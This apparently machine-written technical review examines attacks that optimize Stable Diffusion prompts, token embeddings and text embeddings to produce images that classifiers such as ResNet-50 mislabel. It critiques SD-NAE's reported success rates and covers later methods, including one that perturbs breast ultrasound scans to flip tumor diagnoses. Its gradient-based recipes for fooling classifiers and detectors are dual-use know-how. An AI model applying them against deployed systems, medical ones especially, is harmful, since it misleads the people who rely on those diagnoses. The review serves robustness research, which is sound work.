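# Searching prompts, text embeddings and editing instructions for images that classifiers mislabel

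## How text steers a diffusion model, and what counts as fooling a classifier

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers use to train and test classifiers. Some researchers search for text inputs that make a diffusion model produce pictures that look natural to people but that a classifier labels wrongly. The usual motive, given in *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is that standard test sets often contain simple compositions, so a high score on them can overstate how well a classifier works, and a generator can supply harder pictures on demand.

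Such a search may find a picture of a cat that the classifier mislabels, or it may change the text input so much that the picture no longer shows a cat. In the second case, a classifier that answers "fox" may be right.

### From prompt to picture

Lin and colleagues explain their attack using the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat" and Stable Diffusion, a family of latent diffusion models. "Latent" means that the network works on a compressed version of the image instead of on pixels. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021). The sizes below are for version 1.4, which Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* runs piece by piece.

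A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds padding until there are 77 of them. Each token has an index in a vocabulary of 49,408 entries, and each index points to a stored vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding. The word "cat" has the same token embedding in every prompt.

The model adds a second vector, which encodes the token's position, to each token embedding. It feeds the 77 sums into the text encoder, a transformer network that passes information only from earlier positions to later ones. The encoder outputs 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each, which together make up the text embedding. In the text embedding, the vector at the position of "cat" also depends on the words before it. Changing the token embedding of "cat" alters the vectors from "cat" onwards, including those for the padding, but not the vectors for "A high-quality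 image of a".

The notebook shows that changing a token embedding changes the picture even when the prompt stays the same. With the prompt "A picture of a puppy", it replaces the token embedding of "puppy" with that of "cat", and the model no longer draws a puppy. It then inserts the average of the vectors for "puppy" and "skunk", which corresponds to no word, and the model draws an animal that is half puppy, half skunk. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) learned a new vector from three to five photographs of an object while keeping the model's weights frozen. That single token embedding was enough to make the model draw the object in new scenes.

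Image generation starts from a random array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, called the initial noise. At each step, a denoising network receives the array, the step number and the text embedding, and predicts the noise in the array. The sampler removes part of that noise and runs the network again, for 30 steps in the notebook's first example. A single step isn't enough because a prediction made from nearly pure noise decodes to a blur. After the last step, a decoder expands the array into a 512 × 512 pixel image, which has 48 times as many numbers.

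The network learned this task from captioned images. Rombach and colleagues compress an image to an array, add known noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and train the network to minimize

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|^2,$$

where $t$ is the step, $y$ the caption and $\tau_\theta(y)$ the text embedding. Captions help with the prediction, so the network learns to use them.

The text enters the network through cross-attention. Each location in the image array produces a query vector, and each of the 77 text vectors produces a key and a value. The layer computes

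$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. In words: every location compares its query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes in the values in those proportions. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the weights as a soft alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the image. A region where an animal is taking shape can draw heavily on the vector for "cat" while the background draws on other words.

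*Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that cross-attention carries information only from text to image. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current leading models instead follow Stable Diffusion 3 and place text vectors and image patches in one sequence, in which every element attends to every other. The prompt still becomes a set of vectors before it reaches the image network, so an attacker can intervene at much the same points.

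One more operation takes place at every denoising step. By default the model often fails to follow the prompt, and the standard remedy is the classifier-free guidance of Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the conditioning at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. When a text-to-image model generates a picture, the network makes one prediction for the prompt and one for an empty prompt, and the sampler combines them:

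$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

The number $s$ is the guidance factor. At $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s = 1$ the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, by a factor of 7.5 at Stable Diffusion's default setting. (Ho and Salimans write the rule with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.) According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), high values make the images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

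The finished picture then goes to the classifier, which computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Lin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

### Where an attacker can intervene

Lin and colleagues write the whole generator as $x = G(z; e_{\text{text}})$, where the image $x$ depends on the initial noise $z$ and the text embedding $e_{\text{text}}$. Writing out the steps before and inside $G$ shows five things an attacker can change to get a cat image that the classifier mislabels.

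| What the attacker changes | For the cat prompt | Part of the conditioning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | Add or replace words around "cat" | Yes |
| Token embedding | Move the 768 numbers that stand for "cat" | Yes |
| Text embedding | Move any of the 77 × 768 numbers that leave the encoder | Yes |
| Guidance factor | Raise or lower $s$ | It sets the strength of the conditioning |
| Initial noise | Choose or optimize the 4 × 64 × 64 starting numbers | No |

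Conditioning is the text that steers the model, in any of its three forms. The guidance factor $s$ is a borderline case, but it counts as conditioning because it multiplies only the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so it affects the image only through the text. The initial noise does not count, because it is independent of the prompt and an attacker can optimize it without changing the request. Image-editing models also take an image as input. The model inside the attack Instruct2Attack, for example, takes a photograph and a written instruction, and both count as conditioning.

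Vectors are easier to search than words because they vary continuously and every stage from token embedding to classifier score is differentiable. An attacker with access to all the networks can therefore compute which small change to a vector's 768 numbers would most reduce the score for "cat". This works with all the weights frozen, as it did when Gal and colleagues used the same method to reproduce an object. Words are discrete, so they need another search method. But anyone can read the resulting text and type it into a different generator, whereas an optimized vector may lie between words and correspond to nothing a person could write.

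Some attacks change the denoising steps and leave the conditioning alone. Classifier guidance, which preceded classifier-free guidance, shifts each sampling step along the gradient of a separate classifier. Ho and Salimans noted that this could be read as an adversarial attack on a classifier, and questioned whether it improved the images or only the classifier-based scores used to rate them. Dai and colleagues later made the guidance deliberately adversarial, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, requires changes to the sampling procedure. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), by Alotaibi and Ahmed, sorts attacks by the role of the diffusion model, with separate groups for perturbed latents and for guidance by scores or classifiers. This scheme is sensible for comparing pipelines, but it does not distinguish a search over words from a search over vectors.

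### Natural adversarial examples

The classic adversarial example is a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels. An attacker starts from an image $x'$ that already has a correct label and searches for an image $x$ with $\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon$ that changes the classifier's prediction. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, $x$ still shows the same object as $x'$, so the label carries over and nobody needs to check the image.

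A natural adversarial example has no such anchor. It is a realistic image whose prediction differs from its human label. Lin and colleagues write the set of them as

$$\mathcal{A} = \{x \in \mathcal{S} \mid O(x) \neq F(x)\},$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $O$ is an oracle that stands for human judgement, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the images that arise naturally in the world and look realistic. Taken strictly, that last condition would exclude everything a generator makes. In practice researchers admit generated images that look realistic enough.

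The name is older than this definition. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier generator that maps a random vector to an image in a single pass. They found the vector for a given image and searched nearby vectors until the classifier's prediction changed. Their condition, $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, compares two predictions without using a human label, so it can be met even when the new prediction is correct. To change the prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings. In one case it turned a tree into a tower, so the prediction "tower" may have been correct.

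Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, included the human label in the definition by requiring that it differ from the classifier's prediction, $o(x) \neq f(x)$. They too searched the random input of a GAN, but theirs also took a class as input, which they kept fixed. The loss had three terms. The first rewarded a wrong prediction by the attacked classifier, the second kept the input vector near its random starting point so that the results would vary, and the third rewarded recognition of the requested class by a second classifier. Five paid workers then labelled each image, or chose "N/A" if it showed nothing legitimate, and the majority vote determined the human label.

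In the handwritten-digit experiments, dropping the pixel limit let the attacker get around a mathematical guarantee, but it also made the images' true labels less certain. One of the classifiers was guaranteed, for 94.2% of test images, to keep its prediction under any change below a set size. That guarantee covers only small changes to existing images, and Song and colleagues generated new ones. Every image they submitted was classified as something other than the requested digit, and the workers confirmed the requested digit in 88.8% of them. For the digit 1, the workers confirmed only 57.3%.

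In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a contest proposal, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) write that once attackers may submit any image, people must judge each one to establish its true class. They chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because it leaves little room for disagreement, and they required the judges to be unanimous.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched real photographs instead of generating images. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every one that a pair of ResNet-50 classifiers got right, along with any for which either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This reduced the dragonfly photographs from 81,413 to 8,925. The researchers also limited how often the same confusion could appear (Persian cats predicted as lynxes were especially common). That left 1,452 dragonfly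 photographs, from which people chose 80 clear ones by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. The researchers estimate human accuracy on it at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, scored around 2%.

ImageNet-A is still in use. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on it, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the best models trained with weaker forms of supervision now outperform the best conventionally supervised models on it. An image is adversarial only relative to a particular classifier, so a newer model may correctly label a photograph that a ResNet-50 mislabels.

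Lin and colleagues turned to Stable Diffusion because filtering can only find what someone has already photographed. A filtered photograph of a dragonfly contains a real dragonfly, but the only evidence that a generated image contains one is the prompt, and the attacker has been altering how the prompt affects the image.

Bringing back a limit on pixel distance from the starting image, usually an ordinary generated cat, would defeat the purpose of the search. A small move in the embedding can change the colours, background and viewpoint all at once, and those variations make the images useful as tests. Limiting the distance in embedding space is more practical and probably helps, but it constrains only vectors, and no known threshold marks where the picture stops being a cat. On the line from "puppy" to "skunk", for example, the puppy disappears at some point that only someone looking at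 the pictures can identify.

### Three labels for every image

Every generated image therefore has three labels. The requested class is the object the prompt names, the human label is what people say the picture shows, and the prediction is the class the classifier assigns. The table gives an invented picture for each way these labels can agree or differ when the requested class is "cat". ImageNet lists breeds such as the Persian cat, and any of them counts as "cat" here.

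| Picture | Requested class | Human label | Prediction | Natural adversarial example? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tabby on a windowsill | cat | cat | cat | No |
| A long-haired cat in snow | cat | cat | lynx | Yes |
| A fox in a cat's pose | cat | fox | fox | No |
| A fox curled up beside a lamp | cat | fox | candle | Yes |
| A fox with a round, flat face | cat | fox | cat | Yes |
| An animal halfway between cat and skunk | cat | none agreed | skunk | Undecided |

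The long-haired cat is a straightforward classifier error, because the picture shows what the prompt named and the prediction is wrong. All three foxes are cases of semantic drift, because the human label no longer matches the prompt. The classifier labels the fox in a cat's pose correctly, so the failure there is the generator's.

A program that compares the prediction with the prompt cannot distinguish these cases. It counts the long-haired cat, the first two foxes and the skunk hybrid as successes but misses the round-faced fox, which the classifier did get wrong. Under Lin and colleagues' formal definition, the fox beside the lamp is a natural adversarial example because people and the classifier disagree about it. In their experiment, however, they counted only images that still showed the requested class.

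The human label also depends on who labels the images and by what rule. Hendrycks and colleagues had graduate students memorize the class list, while Lin and colleagues judged the pictures themselves and picked classes that left them little doubt. For the skunk hybrid, the rule alone could determine whether the prediction counts as an error. Under the majority vote of Song and colleagues, three "cat" answers out of five would make it a cat and the prediction an error, whereas Brown and colleagues would have discarded the picture.

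## Optimizing the embedding of the class word

The SD-NAE attack changes only one vector, the token embedding of the word that names the requested class. The rest of the prompt, the initial noise and the weights of every network stay fixed. Lin and colleagues presented the attack in 2024 in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in a paper with two pages of main text. Several groups have since re-run it as a baseline for their own attacks, and their results help fill gaps in the short paper.

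### The objective and the search

In the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", let $e_k$ be the stored token embedding of "cat" and $\hat{e}_k$ the copy that the search may change. Lin and colleagues look for the vector that solves

$$\min_{\hat{e}_k}\; L\big(F(G(z; e_{\text{text}})),\, y\big) + \lambda\, R(\hat{e}_k, e_k), \qquad e_{\text{text}} = E(e_0, \ldots, \hat{e}_k, \ldots, e_{K-1}).$$

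Here $E$ is the text encoder, $K$ the length of the padded prompt, $G$ the generator, $z$ the initial noise and $F$ the classifier. $L$ is a loss on the classifier's output for the finished picture. $R$ measures how far the vector has moved, and $\lambda$ weights that distance.

The loss $L$ depends on whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. If the attacker wants "lynx", $y$ is "lynx" and $L$ is the cross-entropy $-\log p_{\text{lynx}}(x)$, where $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$. Minimizing this loss raises the probability of "lynx". If any wrong label is acceptable, $y$ is the correct label, "cat", and the sign is reversed, so $L = \log p_{\text{cat}}(x)$. This loss drops from about −0.1 to −2.3 when the probability of "cat" drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

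Neither version contains the human label. One way to raise the score for "lynx" is to draw a lynx, and one way to lower the score for "cat" is to draw something else. Song and colleagues had guarded against this with a second classifier that had to recognize the requested class. Lin and colleagues rely on the penalty instead, on the assumption that a vector close to the original still produces a cat. For $R$ they suggest the Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. (With cosine similarity the penalty has to be one minus the similarity, because the similarity itself is largest when the two vectors coincide.)

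In each pass of the search, Stable Diffusion uses the current $\hat{e}_k$ in place of "cat" and turns the fixed initial noise into a 128 × 128 pixel picture, in 20 denoising steps at a guidance factor of 7.5. The program enlarges the picture to 224 × 224, the input size for ResNet-50, and the classifier returns its scores. If the prediction is not "cat", a person has to decide whether the picture still shows a cat.

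The program then computes the loss and backpropagates it through the classifier, the decoder, the denoising steps and the text encoder to get the gradient with respect to $\hat{e}_k$. The program uses this gradient to adjust $\hat{e}_k$ slightly, then starts again from the same noise. The sampler is deterministic, so any difference between successive images comes from the change in $\hat{e}_k$.

Generating one adversarial picture takes about a minute and 22 GB of GPU memory because it requires backpropagation through 20 denoising steps. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the pictures small. They expect newer samplers, which need only one to four denoising steps, to reduce both the time and the memory.

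They also describe a version that attacks detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on 1,000 classes returns one of them even for an object that belongs to none, so a common safeguard is to flag any picture whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. To get a picture of an ordinary cat flagged, the attacker minimizes the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution, which pushes every probability towards 1 in 1,000. To get a picture of an unlisted object accepted, the attacker names that object in the prompt and raises the probability of any listed class. Lin and colleagues tested neither attack. The second has the same loophole as the main objective, because a search that raises the probability of "broccoli" may produce a picture of broccoli, which the detector should accept.

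### Eighty-seven successes in 200 runs

Lin and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes at random, generated 100 pictures of each, and kept the 25 classes on which ResNet-50 scored at least 90%. From these they picked by hand ten whose meaning was clear to them: broccoli, candle, forklift, fountain, gorilla, strawberry, hamster, jellyfish, lion and microphone. For each class they prepared 20 initial noises that produced pictures ResNet-50 labelled correctly, then ran 20 optimization steps from each of the 200 noises.

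A run succeeded if, at any step, ResNet-50 misclassified a picture that the researchers judged still showed the requested class. By this standard, 87 runs (43.5%) succeeded. The successful pictures differ from their starting pictures in colour, background, viewing angle and style.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with other things to search. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals and treat the runs as independent.

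| What the search changed | Generator | Successes in 200 runs | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token embedding of the class word | Stable Diffusion | 87 | 43.5% | 36.8–50.4% |
| Text embedding | Stable Diffusion | 40 | 20% | 15.0–26.1% |
| Initial noise | Stable Diffusion | 20 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| Random input vector | BigGAN | 28 | 14% | 9.9–19.5% |

The last row shows the older approach for comparison. Lin and colleagues applied the loss of Song and colleagues to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, and reported the best of several settings. Some pictures barely changed during the search, and others turned into nonsense. They say that even some of the pictures they counted as successes look unnatural. Song and colleagues had reached more than 84% with their own GANs, but on pictures of digits and faces, which contain much less, and with classifiers that had at most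 ten labels.

Lin and colleagues hypothesize about why optimizing the class word worked so much better than optimizing the other two parts of Stable Diffusion, the initial noise and the text embedding. The initial noise passes through many denoising steps before it becomes a picture, which may weaken the gradient on its way back. The text embedding covers every position in the prompt, so a search can end up changing padding and other positions that hardly affect the subject.

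The argument about the noise needs an addition, because the gradient for the token embedding also passes back through the denoising steps. But the denoising network uses the text anew at every step, so this gradient is a sum:

$$\nabla_{\hat{e}_k} L = J^\top \sum_{t=1}^{20} g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient that arrives through the use of the text at step $t$, and $J$ describes how the text embedding changes with $\hat{e}_k$. The last few steps have a short path to the picture and may contribute a usable signal even if the early ones don't. The initial noise enters only once, at the far end of the chain.

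The text embedding's lower rate of 20% reflects what the search reached in 20 steps, not a smaller number of errors to find. A search over the text embedding can reach every embedding that the token search can, so with unlimited searching it could not do worse.

Step size could explain much of the ranking. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for the token embedding and do not say whether they retuned it for the other two searches. At that rate, 20 steps would move each number in the initial noise by roughly 0.02, which is too little for a meaningful search when the numbers have a standard deviation of 1.

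In *Breaking Free*, Kotyan, Mao and colleagues (2024) allowed more noise, letting each number in the embedding shift by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They searched with an evolution strategy, which tries batches of random variations and moves towards the better ones without using gradients. ResNet-50 mislabelled 35.5%, 50.0% and 63.7% of the resulting images, respectively. Their re-run of SD-NAE, on the same small version of Stable Diffusion that Lin and colleagues had used, had a rate of between 36.2% and 42.0%.

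These are raw fooling rates, and the evolution strategy could generate well over a thousand pictures per run, while SD-NAE generates 20. The comparison therefore does not show that the noise is better to search, but it does suggest that the 10% in the table has more to do with the search budget and method than with the noise.

### What keeps the cat a cat

The penalty in the objective is meant to preserve the label. Lin and colleagues note that its weight $\lambda$ can often be zero when the number of steps is small, because the vector cannot move far. They used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate's gradient by its recent size, so that the coordinate moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. Twenty steps of 0.001 add up to about 0.02 per coordinate, so the small learning rate and early stop preserve the label in place of the penalty.

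Kotyan and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ on 300 pictures. The raw fooling rate against ResNet-50 was 36.2% with no penalty, 38.0% at $\lambda = 0.1$, and 42.0% at both 0.2 and 0.3. The penalty should have lowered the rate if it restrained the search, so these results give no evidence that it did. With 300 pictures per setting, the rise could easily be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues use a set of pictures to support the idea that a movement of 0.02 is small enough to preserve the label. They moved the class word's token embedding in stages, up to 0.025 per coordinate, along a random vector whose entries are each +1 or −1, and observed that the picture keeps its subject while the movement is small.

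This is weaker support than it looks. In a space of several hundred dimensions, typically less than a twentieth of the length of a random shift lies along any direction chosen beforehand. The search instead follows the gradient that lowers the classifier's score for "cat", and if the classifier is any good, making the image look less like a cat is one way to lower that score. The search may therefore stop producing cats at a distance where random shifts still produce them.

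Re-runs of SD-NAE support this. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (Haque, Li and colleagues, 2024) ran it for 25 steps at the same learning rate as a baseline for its own variant. The prompt for a hamster produced a human, the one for a monarch butterfly a tiger, and the one for a fountain a forest. When a particular wrong label was also required, the success rate fell to 0%, which the paper attributes to the vector having to move so far that the picture lost its subject. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) also reports that SD-NAE often produces perceptually invalid pictures. Both groups had reason to show bad cases because they were promoting competing methods, but the change from a hamster to a human is hard to dispute.

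Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give counts for one class, broccoli. Of 100 pictures generated before any search, 8 (8%) looked unnatural. Of the 400 generated during the search (20 runs of 20 steps), 24 (6%) did not look like normal broccoli, so the search does not seem to have made the problem worse.

That comparison is unreliable for two reasons. ResNet-50 had labelled all 20 starting pictures correctly, and this selection had probably removed some of the odd ones already, so the fair figure for comparison may be lower than 8%. More importantly, the 6% is a share of all 400 pictures, while the fooling rate depends only on the ones that ResNet-50 mislabelled. If it mislabelled 40, the 24 odd pictures could account for more than half of those or none of them.

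Lin and colleagues report only the verified fooling rate. The raw rate, which counts every run that produced a wrong prediction before anyone looked at the pictures, would show how often the pictures drifted from the requested class. If ResNet-50 predicted the wrong class in 90 runs, drift was rare, but if it did so in 170, about half of the apparent successes were pictures that no longer showed the requested class.

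### What the 43.5% depends on

Chance alone leaves a fairly wide interval, 36.8% to 50.4%, and that assumes the 200 runs are independent. But there were 20 runs for each of ten classes, and a lion may be much easier to disguise than a forklift. Lin and colleagues give no rates by class. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same class, the 200 runs would carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 32% to 55%. Even the wider interval applies only to classes like the ten they tested, which they did not choose at random.

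ResNet-50 does well on generated pictures of these classes and people can readily name them, so the attack probably looks weaker than it would on harder classes, where the classifier starts with less confidence. But choosing classes this way also removes those where the generator is at fault. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet labels without any attack, and a ResNet-50 labelled only 40% of them correctly. Some of the labels are ambiguous words, such as "drake" and "black widow". After they discarded every label whose test picture ResNet-50 got wrong, 466 labels remained and accuracy rose to 72%. Without such a filter, pictures that are mislabelled because the generator misinterpreted the prompt can be counted as successful attacks.

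In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran SD-NAE on all 1,000 labels, with six pictures for each. They paired every attacked picture with an unattacked one and counted only pairs in which the classifier got the unattacked picture right. The search used only ResNet-50, yet the success rate averaged 47.4% across ResNet-50 and five other classifiers.

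That result is similar to the 43.5%, but it measures something else because it counts successes without a human check. Classifiers that played no part in the search may make wrong predictions because they share a weakness, or because of semantic drift. Once a picture no longer shows a shark, every competent classifier will disagree with the prompt. The attacked pictures differed a great deal from their partners, averaging 0.43 on MS-SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. Hu and colleagues themselves write that it is hard to determine whether the result of this kind of search fools the classifier or the generator.

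They also tried coarser labels, so that calling a great white shark a tiger shark no longer counted as an error, and the rate fell from 47.4% to 31.8%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompt also changed to name both the broad and the narrow class, but some of the original errors were probably confusions between similar classes. Lin and colleagues chose their ten classes for clear meaning, which should help the human judges, but the classifier could still mistake one of these classes for a similar one.

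The raw rate also depends on the classifier. In the re-run by Kotyan and colleagues, it was between 22.9% and 28.0% against ViT-L/14, a larger, transformer-based network, and between 36.2% and 42.0% against ResNet-50.

The small size of the pictures probably raises the rate. Enlarging them from 128 × 128 pixels to 224 × 224 triples the number of pixels but adds no detail, and ResNet-50 was trained on detailed photographs. The starting pictures all passed this test, so blur alone doesn't explain the errors. But when fur and edges are blurred, a smaller change may be enough to make the classifier err. Blur also makes it harder for a person to tell whether a picture still shows a hamster. Lin and colleagues report no run at a higher resolution.

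Counting a success at any step raises the rate by design, since each run gets about 20 chances. Suppose that every step had the same independent chance $q$ of producing a valid, mislabelled picture. The chance of at least one in 20 steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^{20},$$

and $q = 2.8\%$ is enough to give 43.5%. Lin and colleagues report that the first success came after 9.66 steps on average. A constant 2.8% per step predicts an average of about 9.6 among the successful runs. An average can't reveal the whole pattern, and successes bunched around the tenth step would fit equally well. But it gives no evidence that errors become more likely as the vector moves further from its starting point, which is what one would expect from a search that makes steady progress.

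One alternative that takes little computation is to leave the prompt alone and generate 20 pictures from 20 new initial noises, which Lin and colleagues do not report trying. Their filter allows ResNet-50 to be wrong on up to 10% of ordinary pictures of a class. Haque and colleagues, who chose ten classes by a similar rule, report an error rate of 4% before any attack. At that rate, by the same formula, a batch of 20 new pictures would contain at least one error 56% of the time. The true figure would be lower if the errors were concentrated in a few classes, and some of the mislabelled pictures would fail a human check. Still, for someone who only wants difficult test pictures, the search may not find them faster than plain generation, which needs no gradients. The search can, however, produce a pair of pictures from the same noise, one labelled correctly and one not.

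Lin and colleagues judged the pictures themselves, knowing the requested class of each one and having a stake in the result. They describe no rule for settling disagreements. If one in five of the pictures they counted as successes should not have counted, the success rate drops from 43.5% to about 35%. Song and colleagues used paid workers and first tested them on real handwritten digits with known labels. The workers' majority vote was right for 99.6% of those digits.

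Lin and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because they left out natural adversarial examples that no longer show the requested class, such as the fox that a classifier labels a candle. The bound holds only if the judgements on the other pictures are sound. It also concerns all natural adversarial examples, including those that don't show the requested class, so it is not a lower bound on how often the classifier mislabels a picture of that class.

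The most useful missing control is a random shift of the embedding. An ordinary picture that ResNet-50 labels correctly may sit so close to a decision boundary that any moderate change sometimes causes a wrong prediction. The control would use the same 200 starting points, move the class word's vector the same distance in random directions over 20 steps, and give the pictures to the same judges. The difference between the rate with optimization and the rate with random shifts would be the effect of following the classifier's gradient.

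Lin and colleagues could have done this with the random ±1 vectors in their set of pictures. Those vectors have the same form as Adam's first step, which changes nearly every coordinate by plus or minus the learning rate. They used the vectors only to show that the subject still appears in the images, and they report no classifier predictions for those images.

Kotyan and colleagues did run a random control, but on the initial noise and with tiny pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. They shifted each number in the noise at random by up to 0.1 and kept trying until the classifier made a mistake. Across two generators and four classifiers, this fooled the classifier on 40% to 57% of the pictures without using its scores. The pictures were badly distorted and faded towards white, so a random control for SD-NAE would need the same human check as the attack.

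## Later searches over text embeddings

SD-NAE relies on small steps to keep the requested class in the picture, and the re-runs suggest that small steps are often not enough. Later attacks still use a classifier's gradient to steer a frozen diffusion model, but they add something to keep the image true to its label: a limit on pixel changes, a real scan as the starting point, a second classifier, a mask around the object, or an unattacked version of the picture. In most of these attacks, the text embedding contributes less to the result than the attack's description suggests.

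### A pixel attack after the embedding search

Haque and colleagues call their variant SD-MIAE, for "Momentum Integrated Adversarial Examples". It first runs the SD-NAE search on the token embedding of the class word. The momentum comes in afterwards and acts on the pixels of the finished picture:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(m_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ pixel steps, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct label with respect to the pixels of $x_{t-1}$. The running sum $m_t$ adds up these gradients, each scaled so that its absolute values add up to one. The number $\mu$ sets how much of the sum carries over to the next step, and at $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally. Each step moves every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$, depending only on the sign of the matching entry in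 $m_t$. With $T$ steps and $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, no value changes by more than $\epsilon$ in total. Haque and colleagues use 30 steps, $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

This second stage produces a classic adversarial example, but from a generated picture instead of a photograph. The test used ten ImageNet classes with ten initial noises each, a small version of Stable Diffusion, and ResNet-50. The researchers checked by hand whether each mislabelled picture still showed its class. Counting only those that did, SD-MIAE succeeded on 79 of the 100 pictures and SD-NAE on 44.

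The pixel stage may account for most of the attack's success. Pixel attacks with access to a classifier's gradients routinely defeat an undefended ResNet-50 without any embedding search. Haque and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to run the pixel stage on the 100 unattacked pictures. The size of their pixel limit is also unclear. The published algorithm clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, and on that scale a limit of 0.2 is a fifth of the full range, several times the usual limits in pixel attacks. But a limit of $\epsilon = 1$ would then allow any picture, and they describe only noticeable artifacts at that setting, so the real scale may be smaller.

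A pixel limit also keeps the final picture close to the one the embedding search produced. If the search turns a hamster into a human, the second stage can only produce a mislabelled picture of a human. Yet in the published examples, SD-MIAE produced hamsters where SD-NAE produced a human, so the embedding stages of the two attacks probably did not run identically. When the attacks had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label, SD-MIAE succeeded on 7% of the pictures and SD-NAE on none. An ordinary pixel attack usually does much better than 7% at that task, which suggests that the embedding stage limits SD-MIAE's success rate.

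### Medical scans

*Prompt2Perturb (P2P)* (Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real picture instead of pure noise. It attacks classifiers that label breast ultrasound scans as showing benign or malignant tumors. One dataset also has a third class for tumor-free scans.

In each of 500 iterations, the program compresses the scan to an array $z$ and adds a little random noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts that noise in a single pass, given a prompt such as "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast". Subtracting the prediction leaves a slightly altered scan, which goes to the classifier. The denoising network stays frozen. In Medghalchi and colleagues' algorithm, the gradient updates the weights of the text encoder, which changes the text embedding, although they describe the attack as updating text embeddings directly.

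The noise level is a random step between 0 and 50, out of 1,000. The paper calls these the early steps because it counts from the clean image, but they come last when a model generates a picture from noise.

This choice of steps limits what the text can do. If $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\hat\epsilon$ the prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ the share of the variance that still comes from the scan, the altered array is

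$$\tilde z = z + \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon).$$

So the text can alter the scan only through errors in the predicted noise. Under Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, these errors are multiplied by about 0.23 at step 50 and 0.14 at step 20. That leaves room to roughen a texture or shift an edge, but little room to move a tumor. The success rates are consistent with this. Against a ResNet-34 on one dataset, the attack succeeded on 83% of scans when noise was added up to step 20 and on 97% up to step 50. Going up to step 100 brought no further gain.

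The loss has a second term, the squared error of the predicted noise, meant to keep the scan similar to the original. By the formula above, this error also measures how far the array has moved. But the algorithm multiplies the classifier's term by more than a thousand, and removing the second term changed the success rate only from 97% to 96%. Medghalchi and colleagues show an example in which the second term reduces streaks. The image is preserved mainly by the use of a real scan, the low noise level and a final rule that picks the altered version closest to the original.

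Across three datasets and three classifiers, the attack changed the prediction on 74% to 98% of the scans that the classifier had labelled correctly. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, a search over the text embedding succeeded in only 20% of runs. Several differences could explain the gap:

- Medghalchi and colleagues allow 500 iterations instead of 20.
- Their gradient passes through the denoising network once, while in SD-NAE it passes through 20 denoising steps.
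- They adjust the encoder's weights, which number more than 100 million, while the text embedding itself has about 59,000 numbers.
- Their classifiers choose between two or three labels, and the smallest dataset has only 163 scans.
- The 20% is a verified fooling rate, and the ultrasound figures are raw ones.

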